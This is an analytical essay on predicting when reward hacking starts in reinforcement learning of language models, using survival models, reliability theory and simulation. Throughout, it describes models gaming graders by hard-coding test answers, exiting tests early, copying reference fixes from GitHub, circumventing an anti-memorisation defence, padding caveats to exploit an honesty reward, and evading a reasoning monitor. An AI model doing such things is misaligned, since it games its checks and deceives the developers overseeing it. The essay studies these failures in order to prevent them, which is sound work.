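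Later in training the hazard may fall instead, because the most susceptible runs have already hacked or because the policy has converged on honest solutions. In the bandit problems Baudry and colleagues studied, H(t) eventually grew like the logarithm of t, which is slower than any positive power of t. So a single value of k is unlikely to hold from step 1 to step 20,000.

Adding more short runs doesn't show how the hazard changes after they end. A thousand clean runs of 200 steps would lower the bound on H(200) to 0.003. That would limit the long run's risk to about 3% if k is 0.5 and 26% if k is 1, but if k is 3 there is effectively no limit. If the hazard is zero until step 400 and large afterwards, as it may have been for rewarded self-praise in Wang and colleagues' experiments, every 200-step run would be clean, no matter how many there were.

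Average performance is easier to extrapolate, because every evaluation gives a score. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits S-shaped curves of performance against compute, and reports that stable recipes follow them predictably enough to extrapolate from smaller runs. But two plausible curves can fit the same early data. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fits one curve that levels off and one that never does to results up to step 200, then compares both with results from continued training to step 350. The curves diverge only after step 200. A model trained on mathematics was closer to the curve that never levels off, while one trained on mathematics and code was closer to the curve that levels off.

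That prediction extrapolated a measurable trend to less than twice the compute. Ten runs without reward hacking have no onsets from which to estimate a trend, and the planned run is a hundred times longer.

### What a cure model would add

The top row of the table is the most favourable case for a cure model. If every susceptible run hacks by step 200, H(t) stops growing there, and the bound of 0.3 applies to a run of any length. The long run's risk is then at most 26%. Lowering that limit to 5% would take 59 clean runs of 200 steps each, or 11,800 steps in total, which is about a hundredth of the number needed if the hazard is constant.

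All of this saving comes from assuming that susceptible runs hack early. We can't test that assumption with runs that show no hacking, because they provide no onset times from which to estimate how long susceptible runs take to start. A cure model would fit these ten runs equally well if all of them were immune or if all were susceptible with onsets after step 200.

Doctors can sometimes fill this gap with outside knowledge. In the leukaemia trial that Mudunkotuwa and colleagues analysed, they could rely on the established view that patients who survive five years are typically cured. Nobody has comparable experience of what happens to clean training runs after step 200.

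Software engineers have a closely related theory for programs that control aircraft and reactors, where a program might contain no faults at all. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) splits the chance of failure-free operation into two parts. Applied to a training recipe, the split is

P(clean to step t) = π + (1 − π) · exp(−H(t))

where π is the probability that the recipe is immune, and H(t) is its cumulative hazard if it is not. The formula looks like the cure model, but π is a degree of belief about a whole recipe, whereas 1 − p in the cure model is the share of its runs that never hack.

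Suppose a developer thinks a recipe is equally likely to be immune or to have a constant 1% hazard of reward hacking per 200 steps. Before any tests, the chance that a 20,000-step run stays clean is 68%. After ten clean test runs of 200 steps each, it is 70%. The forecast hardly changes because a recipe with a 1% hazard would pass all ten tests 90% of the time. If the alternative to immunity were a 30% hazard per 200 steps, the same ten runs would raise the probability of immunity from 50% to 97%.

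As t grows, the second part of the formula shrinks towards zero, leaving only π. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) proves a similar result for software. Over a long enough future, confidence that the software will run without failing falls to the lowest probability that it has no faults, given the assessor's beliefs and the test results. If testing has already produced a failure, that confidence falls to zero. A single hack among the ten runs would likewise show that the recipe isn't immune, although some of its runs might still be.

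A long series of successes also means something different if the software may be perfect. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) considers a sceptic who suspects that the tests are correlated, so that one success makes the next more likely. As successes accumulate, the sceptic's confidence in the software rises and then falls towards zero, because correlation becomes the better explanation. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that confidence doesn't collapse if the assessor starts out thinking that the software may be perfect. In its example, an assessor is 70% confident that a reactor protection system contains no faults.

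Ten runs of the same recipe, each with separate random sampling, are independent tests of that recipe. But they all start from the same model and see the problems in the same order, so they provide much less evidence than ten independent tests would about what would happen with a different order.

### What the clock should count

So far, we have measured time in training steps. This is natural when the short and long runs have the same settings, but the number of steps doesn't show how many chances the policy has had to find an exploit.

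Suppose the policy uses an exploit in one of every million rollouts, and each training step samples 256 rollouts. A run of 200 steps produces 51,200 rollouts and has about a 5% chance of sampling the exploit. A run of 20,000 steps produces 5.12 million and has a 99% chance. Even with ten 200-step runs, there is a 60% chance that none of them samples the exploit, and those runs would then provide no information on what the policy would do after finding it.

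Runs with different batch sizes are easier to compare by rollouts than by steps. Two hundred steps produce 25,600 rollouts in Prime Intellect's experiments, but 204,800 at the largest setting that Deng and colleagues used for their 4B model. The second run therefore has eight times as many chances to find an exploit.

The number of rollouts is a poor predictor of what happens next, though, because the policy changes only when it is updated. If an experimenter sampled all 51,200 rollouts in one step, the policy might find the exploit many times but would be updated only once. Group size also matters. Plyusov and colleagues found that groups of 8 suppressed rare solutions more than groups of 2 or 32 did, so two runs with the same number of rollouts can end up with different chances of sampling an exploit.

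The number of updates is a better measure of how long amplification has had to act, but very easy and very hard problems often contribute nothing to an update, as *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) also notes. GRPO learns from differences in reward between rollouts on the same problem, so a group whose rollouts all succeed or all fail gives no signal. Suppose the policy solves each problem 95% of the time and samples 128 rollouts per step. On average, about six groups give a signal if the rollouts are divided into 32 groups of 4, and about four and a half do if they are divided into 8 groups of 16. When the policy has mastered most of its problems, it may learn little over thousands of steps.

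The size of the updates also depends on the learning rate, which Deng and colleagues lowered along a cosine curve. If such a curve ends at zero, the learning rates in a 200-step run add up to only 100 steps at the peak rate. A 20,000-step run with the same peak reaches that total by about step 100, so by this measure the short run covers only about the first 100 steps of the long one.

### Counting rewarded exploits

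The most useful clock may be the number of exploits that have earned a reward. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to solve mathematics problems, with another language model judging its answers. Such judges sometimes accept junk, such as a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:". The researchers defined a pattern's exposure as

exposure = rollouts per step × chance the policy produces the pattern × chance the judge accepts it

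This is the expected number of rewarded exploits per step at the start of training. The untrained policy produced the kinds of junk they studied in only 19 of 174,760 answers, so they first fine-tuned it on data containing junk answers at several frequencies. They then did 36 main training runs of 300 steps each, with 256 rollouts per step.

Hacking took off in 12 of the runs, and in each of them the pattern with the highest exposure took off first. They counted onset from a sustained rise of at least 5 percentage points in successful exploits, a much lower threshold than the 50% Deng and colleagues used. Doubling the exposure roughly halved the time to onset, which followed

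onset step ≈ 281 / exposure^1.03

Before onset, the winning pattern had earned between 234 and 804 rewards, so sampling an exploit once was far from enough to trigger onset in these runs. That range is wide, but Lyu and colleagues tested the formula in ten further runs, recording their predictions before training. They named the right pattern in nine, and all nine onsets fell within the predicted 90% window. Some windows were wide, such as steps 44 to 153.

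These runs also give a rough value for k. The hazard rose by a factor of about 10.5 for each unit of log exposure, or about 5 for each doubling. If doubling exposure simply halves the time to onset, and onset times follow a Weibull curve, it multiplies the hazard by 2^k, so k is about 2.4. A run ten times longer would then be equivalent to about 220 short ones. This estimate is uncertain, since the 95% interval for the hazard ratio, 5.1 to 58.8, gives a range of about 40 to 12,000 short runs. The runs also used different judges and patterns rather than repeating one recipe. Still, k is above 1 across the whole interval, which favours fewer, longer tests.

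The formula also shows how every short run could be clean while a long one hacks. Even if a judge accepted all the junk, the policy without special fine-tuning would have an exposure below 0.03, so by the formula hacking would start no earlier than about step 10,400. The control runs without planted junk were clean for all 300 steps, and almost any practical number of repeats would be clean too.

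That is a large extrapolation, to an exposure about 70 times lower than the lowest at which a pattern took off first. At such low rates, the pattern might disappear before it earned enough rewards. Junk that the judge rejected became rarer during training, and in one run a pattern disappeared even though the judge accepted it 90% of the time.

Rewarded exploits don't always bring a run closer to hacking. On easy problems, patterns with exposures of up to 9.4 never became common. The judges accepted 61–67% of all answers there, compared with 19–23% on hard problems, so an accepted exploit's reward was closer to its group's average. On hard problems, an accepted exploit carried about 2.6 times as much weight in the update. If the judge accepts a pattern no more often than the policy's average answer, the pattern can keep earning rewards throughout a run without becoming more common.

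### Simulating runs instead of waiting for them

Deng and colleagues built SimHack, published in October 2026, to predict onset before a run starts. They collected 325 runs of 33 recipes, totaling more than 75,000 steps and 19.3 million rollouts and using about 9,000 GPU-hours. Nearly all the runs had the `run_tests()` loophole, and 20 had the loophole that let a program pass by hard-coding the example tests.

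SimHack doesn't simulate a language model. For each training problem, it keeps three probabilities: that the policy solves the problem, hacks it or does something else. At each simulated step it takes the problems that the recipe prescribes, draws outcomes at random from their probabilities, and compares each reward with the others for the same problem, as GRPO does. It then updates the probabilities for every problem, including those it didn't draw. In simplified form, the update is

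S(t+1) ∝ α(B) · S(t) + β(B)

Here S is the table of probabilities and B is the batch of outcomes just drawn. The factor α strengthens or weakens existing tendencies, and β adds new ones. Both depend on learned links between problems, so a successful hack on one problem can raise the probability of hacking on another. The learning rate scales each update.

In the main test, Deng and colleagues fitted these links to ten runs of Qwen3-0.6B that used the same recipe. To predict runs of the larger Qwen3-4B, they sampled 1,024 answers to each problem from the untrained model to estimate its starting probabilities, then simulated each new recipe 100 times. They repeatedly split ten real runs of each recipe into two groups of five, and compared SimHack's prediction of one group's median onset with the prediction from the other group.

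| Qwen3-4B recipe | SimHack's error | Error of five real runs |
|---|---|---|
| Random order, first version | 13.3% | 16.9% |
| Random order, second version | 13.8% | 27.9% |
| Most-hacked problems first | 7.9% | 27.4% |
| Most-hacked problems last | 18.1% | 44.5% |
| Easiest problems first | 9.5% | 8.8% |
| 32 rollouts per problem | 19.3% | 40.3% |
| 64 rollouts per problem | 8.5% | 22.3% |
| Lower learning rate | 0% | 0% |
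| Average | 11.3% | 23.5% |

SimHack also ranked the recipes better than five real runs did, with a rank correlation of 0.85 rather than 0.67 between predicted and actual median onsets.

A simulation can predict a recipe better than five real runs of it because the median of those runs varies by chance, as does the median of the five runs being predicted. A forecast equal to the recipe's true median would be subject only to the second source of variation, so its error would typically be about 1/√2 of the real runs' 23.5%, or 17%. SimHack's error was even lower, probably partly by luck. The 23.5% error also shows how unreliable five runs are even when the horizon isn't a problem.

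SimHack had almost no advantage in predicting the earliest onsets. Deng and colleagues also predicted the step by which 20% of runs would have hacked, which a developer who wants to stop before hacking starts would care about more than the median. They used a score that penalises overestimates more heavily than underestimates. SimHack's average loss was 7.9%, against 8.3% for five real runs. With 32 rollouts per problem, SimHack did worse, with a loss of 14.4% against 3.8%.

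The ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours, less than three runs of the larger model, and the simulations that follow need almost no compute. Estimating the starting probabilities takes more compute than this suggests, because 1,024 answers to each of 992 problems come to about a million rollouts, which is what 20 ordinary runs produce.

Deng and colleagues also used low-compute simulations to find the four problem orders that delayed hacking by 96.6%. Across these and four ordinary orders, the predicted and actual onsets had a rank correlation of 0.79. With the chosen orders, the models solved 4.7% more problems honestly before onset. All eight recipes used the same problems, so a test run's onset can be a poor guide to the onset in a run that differs only in problem order.

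The simulator's design also suggests why more rollouts per problem can make hacking start earlier. Extra rollouts mainly make it more likely that a rare hack is sampled. They don't make SimHack's updates larger, because it averages the signal over each problem's rollouts. The simulator therefore measures the time to discover a hack in rollouts, and the time to amplify it in steps weighted by the learning rate.

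SimHack can also rank problems by how strongly a hack on one spreads to the rest. The top-ranked problem was to count the ways to colour a grid, and the policy's program returned stored answers for three inputs and 0 for every other input. Such blatant hard-coding was rare at first, so a developer who looked only for the most frequent failures might have missed it.

### What SimHack has not predicted

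The zero errors are for the recipe with the lower learning rate. Its ten runs probably all reached the horizon without hacking, so their onset was recorded as the last step. Both methods also have exactly zero error for the 20% point, which would be hard to explain if even a few of the runs had hacked. If none did, SimHack correctly predicted no onset before the horizon, but the result doesn't show when hacking would have begun after it.

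Leaving that recipe out raises the average errors to 12.9% for SimHack and 26.9% for five real runs, so the comparison hardly changes. The rank correlation may depend more on that recipe, because a recipe that never reaches onset is easy to rank last.

The same scoring rule could affect the 96.6% delay. If hacking under ordinary orders began at step 80 to 100, as in *Steering RL Training*, the chosen orders would have delayed it to about step 160 to 200. Runs of the 4B model lasted 193 steps on average, so some probably ended without hacking, and the true delay could be longer than reported.

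All the recipes in the main test also drew on one pool of 992 problems. SimHack learns separate links for each problem, so it can reorder those problems but has no links for a new one. The 325 runs averaged 232 steps, so a simulation of 20,000 steps would be far longer than anything Deng and colleagues checked, and small errors in each update would carry into the next.

The developer with ten clean runs faces a more basic obstacle. SimHack estimates how hacking spreads from runs in which it did spread, so it can't be fitted to reference runs that contain no hacks. It also starts from the hacks in its initial samples, and an exploit with a probability of one in a million per rollout would appear about once in a million rollouts.

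### When every short run is clean

Engineers who don't have time to wait for a product to fail often test it under greater stress. *Assurance for sample size determination in reliability demonstration testing* describes plans in which engineers run items until they fail under test stresses, then use the failure times to estimate reliability under the stress that matters. *Heart Valve Component Fatigue Demonstration Testing Attribute and Variables Demonstration Test Planning* also recommends testing units until they fracture, because how they fail is informative.

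Lyu and colleagues' planted junk is a test of this kind. The experimenter raises an exploit's frequency until it takes off within 300 steps, then uses the observed onsets to estimate how onset depends on frequency. The developer could then measure the exploit's natural frequency and calculate whether it would take off within 20,000 steps.

The calculation can be wrong even without much extrapolation. When Lyu and colleagues planted only two patterns instead of fourteen, hacking began at 0.62 to 0.73 times the predicted step, because the winning patterns gathered rewards faster than those in the main runs. The errors could be larger for natural exploits than for planted ones. The method also covers only exploits the developer already knows about.

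Developers can measure more in a short run than whether the model hacked, which helps with exploits that are still rare but becoming more common. In the main training run that Beigi and colleagues describe, the share of programs that passed the complete tests peaked at 49% near step 100, then fell to 12% as hacking took over. A test run stopped at step 100 would have looked like a success. A developer who tracked the PRIME score in ten clean runs could at least see whether it was still rising at step 200.

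## How production training differs from a longer experiment

Every projection from short runs assumes that the training process stays the same, which is rarely true of production training, in which a company trains a model it intends to release. Production runs are longer and use larger batches, and their problems come from many environments, each with its own tasks, tools and grader. Staff add and repair environments during the run, and sometimes stop it and return to an earlier checkpoint. Some of these differences raise the hazard and others lower it, and ten short runs of a fixed recipe can't show by how much.

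### Length and batch size

Most published experiments on reward hacking last 100 to 400 steps. The longest reinforcement learning runs documented in 2025 and 2026 are tens of times longer. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues trained one model for 7,400 steps, using 100,000 GPU-hours, and a larger one for 7,100 steps. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek-AI reports 10,400 steps for its reasoning model R1-Zero. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the most steps, 20,000, but its models were small enough to train on four consumer graphics cards.

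Counting steps can also make a production run look shorter than it is. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes how Xiaomi trained two models on 1,568 problems per step, with 16 rollouts per problem. The published timeline covers only 30 steps, but those contain about 15 times as many rollouts as a 200-step experiment.

| Training | Steps | Rollouts per step | Total rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Steering RL Training* | 200 | 256 | 51,200 |
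| *MiMo-V2.6*, published timeline | 30 | 25,088 | about 750,000 |
| R1-Zero | 10,400 | 512 | about 5.3 million |
| *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, longest setting | 20,000 | 4,096 | about 82 million |

In *Two Clocks*, Li, Quan and colleagues (2026) tested which of these units matters for a different failure, training collapse. They compared batch sizes and scaled the learning rate with the square root of the batch size, a common rule. Without the usual clipping of updates, runs with batches of 4,096 rollouts collapsed after 56 to 80 updates, while a run with batches of 512 lasted 648. They all collapsed after about the same number of rollouts, between 30,000 and 50,000.

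In experiments by Li and colleagues, at the highest learning rate, the larger batch needed 2.3 times as many rollouts to reach the same accuracy, but 3.4 times fewer steps. If an exploit spreads the way other learned behaviour does, a larger batch would raise the hazard of reward hacking per step but lower it per rollout. This is only a guess, because the experiments didn't study hacking.

A longer run has a higher total chance of hacking unless the hazard has fallen to zero. The KL penalty can also loosen in a long run, because developers may stop measuring it from the starting model. DeepSeek replaced R1-Zero's reference model with the current policy every 400 steps. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes a similar reset, which restored stability when a long run began to deteriorate. After each reset, the policy can move just as far again. In the earlier example with a penalty of β = 0.5, the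 probability of an exploit on an unsolvable problem could rise from 0.09% to at most 0.7%. If the policy reached its limit before every reset, that limit would rise to 4.7% in the second period, 27% in the third and 73% in the fourth. R1-Zero's penalty of 0.001 was too weak to impose such a limit even before the first reset.

### Predicting an average and predicting a rare event

Khatri and colleagues did predict the results of a very long run from its first half. They fitted this curve to the share of held-out problems the model solved:

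R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here C is the compute spent so far, R₀ is the starting pass rate, A is the level the curve approaches, C_mid is the compute at which half the gain is reached, and B sets the curve's steepness. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely matched the pass rate up to 100,000. Three separate runs of the recipe gave values of A within about 0.02 of each other.

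This worked partly because the pass rate is an average over many answers. Every 100 steps, the researchers sampled 16 answers to each of 1,000 problems. An exploit with a probability of one in a million would have about a 1.6% chance of appearing in each set of 16,000 answers, and would appear about once across all the evaluations in the 7,400-step run. The researchers would have no trend to fit, and because training samples more answers than the evaluations do, the exploit could appear there first.

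The pass rate is an average over 16,000 answers, so lucky and unlucky samples mostly cancel out. But hacking starts only once per run, and a few early samples may decide when. Three runs could therefore have almost identical pass rates for thousands of steps and still start hacking at very different times.

The forecast also applies only to stable recipes with a fixed model and fixed training data. Some of the variants Khatri and colleagues tried became unstable after about 4,000 GPU-hours. A deliberate change can also make a forecast wrong. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of R1-Zero's answers, and the model's accuracy jumped. No curve fitted to the first 8,000 steps would have predicted that. Hacking could also cause a jump in reward, so a developer who sees reward rise above its forecast should check for harmless causes first, then look for an exploit.

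### Many environments at once

Most hacking experiments use one environment with one to three known loopholes. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) reports training teams of AI agents in 147 environments, and Xiaomi used thousands for its general office tasks alone. More environments raise the chance that the policy learns to hack somewhere. If each of 147 environments had an independent 2% chance of being hacked during a run, the chance of at least one being hacked would be 95%.

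Training on many environments also makes it harder to say whether the run as a whole has hacked. If a policy hacks every time in one of 147 equally common environments and never in the others, hacks make up only 0.7% of its rollouts, so the run would count as clean even under the 2% threshold that MacDiarmid and colleagues use. Recording a separate onset for each environment makes more sense. Each environment also gets a smaller share of the rollouts, which lowers the hazard in that environment. Whether a hack then spreads to other environments probably depends on the model, as EleutherAI's comparison of Qwen and GPT-OSS suggests.

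The way developers choose problems probably raises the hazard more than the number of environments does. The best candidates for immune runs were the four that stayed clean on easy problems, perhaps because they had little left to gain from the exploit. Developers try to avoid that situation in production training. Khatri and colleagues permanently dropped any problem the model solved at least 90% of the time, and Xiaomi discarded groups that gave no signal and kept sampling until the batch was full. Both practices concentrate training on problems the policy can't yet solve reliably, where an exploit has the biggest advantage.

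Zarov and colleagues sampled environments more often when the policy's reward in them was changing quickly. Because a newly discovered exploit makes reward change quickly, their program could send more rollouts to an environment just as the policy was learning to hack it, and sample that environment less only once the reward had levelled off.

### New environments and repairs

Developers also add environments during a run, which can restart learning that had nearly stopped. *RLVE* (2025) began with a small model whose performance had levelled off after more than 20,000 GPU-hours on about 136,000 problems. Another 3,600 GPU-hours on the same problems raised its average score by 0.5 percentage points, while about 1,100 GPU-hours on new environments raised it by 3.4 points. Similarly, a hazard of reward hacking that had faded as the policy mastered its old problems could rise again when new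 ones are added. A flat survival curve from the old problems wouldn't show this, so each large addition should count as the start of a new observation period.

Fixing environments lowers the hazard of reward hacking, but often by less than one would hope. During one run, Zarov and colleagues audited tens of thousands of sessions every one to three days and made 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories. They found 60 environments that gave the model some form of the reference answer. Some coding tasks contained the official solution in the project's version history. After the researchers removed the solution from one set of tasks, agents in 24 of 66 sessions downloaded the project or its fix from GitHub instead. Those 24 sessions earned an average reward of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the other 42.

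In a second example, a policy got around a defence designed to stop the exploit. Agents had to write a C compiler, and the grader changed variable names and spacing in the test programs so that stored answers wouldn't work. One agent ran an existing compiler on the public programs and stored the results in a table that ignored names and spacing. The table matched all 518 altered programs and scored 1,247, while the best honest score was 289. In a survival model, each repair removes one source of hazard and leaves the others, including any that training didn't push the policy to explore while the first exploit worked.

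Xiaomi tried to remove exploits before training began. It had a separate "hack agent" attack the environments, fixed the exploits the agent found, and repeated this until the agent found no more. On most coding tasks, an automated grader set the reward for confirmed hacks to zero during training so that updates would not reinforce them. Confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of rollouts throughout. This is good evidence that such measures keep hacking rare, but it covers only the hacks Xiaomi detected. Even 2% would be about 500 rollouts per step.

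### Stronger models and what they have read

A stronger model can solve more problems honestly, so it has less to gain from exploits. But it can also find exploits that a weaker model would miss, and developers tend to give it harder problems. Overall, a stronger model is probably more likely to hack. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues trained a model the size of Claude Opus, one of Anthropic's large models, on 80 production environments with known loopholes, and it learned to hack. One of the researchers wrote that hacking is very hard to eliminate from very large amounts of reinforcement learning and will probably get harder to eliminate as models get smarter. The experiment doesn't show how often hacking arises in ordinary production, because the researchers chose the environments for their loopholes.

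Whether a model hacks depends on more than its strength. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) gave models three programs written by a teammate that had learned to hack, then asked them to solve other problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro hacked in 69% of its answers and GPT-5.5 in 0.8%, although both are strong models. The experiment tested finished models, but it suggests that hacking could also spread between agents when developers train them in teams that read each other's work.

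Knowledge of an exploit may matter as much as ability. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues studied three ways to fool a test program: the early exit and the always-equal object from the experiments above, and an added file that changes failed tests to passes. All three were possible in the environments Anthropic used to train Claude Sonnet 3.7, but none occurred during training. When the researchers gave a model documents describing the hacks and then trained it with reinforcement learning, it learned to use the hacks.

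So the environments hadn't prevented these hacks. Sonnet 3.7 had either never sampled them or sampled them too rarely for them to spread, and a different starting model was enough to change the outcome. This is evidence against the environments making runs permanently immune, but it doesn't show that Sonnet 3.7 would have found the hacks with more training, and a single run can't show whether another seed would have found them. Sonnet 3.7 also wasn't immune to hacking in general, since Anthropic found that it had learned other hacks. A claim that a run is immune should therefore specify the exploits and what the starting model knew about them.

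Other researchers have repeated the experiment on open models with mixed results. Hu and colleagues trained four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Unlike the document-trained GPT-OSS models of Golechha and colleagues, all four learned to hack within 500 steps, though one did so later and less often than the others. The four models favoured different hacks, even though the loopholes were the same. In a separate test where the prompt described the hacks, forbidding them delayed and reduced hacking but didn't prevent it.

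Later models may not need special documents to learn these three hacks, because papers and public code now describe them in detail, and Golechha and colleagues published the documents they used. A model trained on such material could start out far more likely to use an exploit than older models were. Suppose the exploit's probability per rollout rises from one in 100 million to one in 100,000, and training doesn't change it. Over R1-Zero's 5.3 million rollouts, the older model would have about a 5% chance of sampling the exploit even once, while the newer model would sample it about 53 times. An experiment on last year's model could therefore badly underestimate the risk for this year's, even with identical environments.

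Developers can also use training data to make reward hacking less likely. After seeing hacks in early experiments, Xiaomi changed an earlier stage of training to include examples in which the model notices its own shortcut and returns to the task. Xiaomi reports that this helped but doesn't say how much.

### Stopping and rewinding

Developers can lower the risk of reward hacking by limiting how long a model trains on a reward they don't trust. In the second stage of training DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek used rewards based on human preferences only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps, because it had found that using them for longer could lead to hacking. A model trained this way may finish without hacking, but only because the developers expected it to hack and stopped in time, so its run isn't evidence of immunity.

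Developers can also undo hacking after it starts. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) reports that in February the company rolled back three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code and replies, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It was also exploiting a reward for honesty by adding many caveats. Anthropic returned to a checkpoint from before the model had learned these behaviors, changed the environments and resumed training.

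After a rollback, "the run" could mean all the training that took place or only the updates that produced the final model. Hacking began in those three days, but Anthropic discarded the updates in which it began, so only the full history includes the onset. Continuing from the checkpoint resembles a replay test, but the environments have changed, so if the model doesn't hack the second time, we can't tell whether the repair or luck prevented it. A survival curve that included only the final versions of runs would omit every onset that staff caught and rolled back, making hacking look rarer than it is.

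Rewinding also changes which hacks remain. Suppose a stretch of training leads to hacking with probability q, staff detect a hack with probability d, and they repeat the stretch unchanged whenever they detect one. The chance that the version they keep contains a hack is

q(1 − d) / (1 − qd)

With q = 50% and d = 90%, rewinding would cut the risk from 50% to about 9%, but all the remaining hacks would be ones that staff had missed. Changing the environments, as Anthropic did, should lower q as well.

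Reward hacking can also go undetected for a long time. Anthropic didn't detect Sonnet 3.7's tendency to hack until late in training. It then built better monitoring, but by spring 2026 it was producing environments faster than it could check them. In April it froze changes to its production environments for about a month, and during the freeze it flagged over 10% of them for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration. A broken task can make hacking more likely because the model can earn its reward only through an exploit. Anthropic also found that human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some automated warnings, which left flawed environments in training for longer.

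Monitoring may become less reliable as models improve. Anthropic later assessed several security incidents that occurred during model evaluations, and found that new monitors that read a model's reasoning would have missed the most serious incident. The model had reasoned that it was in a simulation, which misled the monitor. If the same thing happened in training, d would fall, and rewinding would leave more hacks behind.

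### What each view advises

If every run eventually hacks, a long period without hacking doesn't justify relaxing precautions. The developer should fix exploits before and during training, keep monitoring until the last step, and use the most easily exploited rewards as briefly as possible. Training extra seeds would mainly delay hacking.

If some runs are immune, extra seeds are much more useful, because the developer can train several, discard those that hack and continue a clean one. Repeating a 100,000-GPU-hour run ten times would take a million GPU-hours, so in practice the developer would branch from a checkpoint or choose among short early runs. There may also be no clean seed to choose. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, both models went back to hacking after about step 25 in all five seeds.

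The value of a clean seed depends on why it is clean. If all runs share the same constant hazard, a clean seed is no safer than a new run. In the earlier example, where half the runs had a hazard of 2% per step and half had 0.1%, a run that is clean at step 200 has a 13% chance of staying clean for another 2,000 steps, compared with 7% for a new run. An immune run would stay clean as long as the conditions that made it immune lasted, but new environments could change them.

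Repairing exploits makes sense whether or not some runs are immune. It lowers the hazard for susceptible runs and wastes only staff time on immune ones. Zarov and colleagues recommend checking that trivial programs, such as ones that always fail or always give the same answer, score close to zero. After a repair, staff should confirm that the old exploit no longer works and look for the next one.

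Monitoring to the end also makes sense whether every run would eventually hack or some are immune, because nobody can yet tell an immune run from one that is slow to hack during training. Saving checkpoints often makes sense in either case too, because a rollback then loses less training and the checkpoints allow replay tests later. If staff rewind, they should repair the environment before they resume. Keeping a clean seed does no harm in either case, provided the developer keeps repairing the environment and monitoring the run as if it could still hack.
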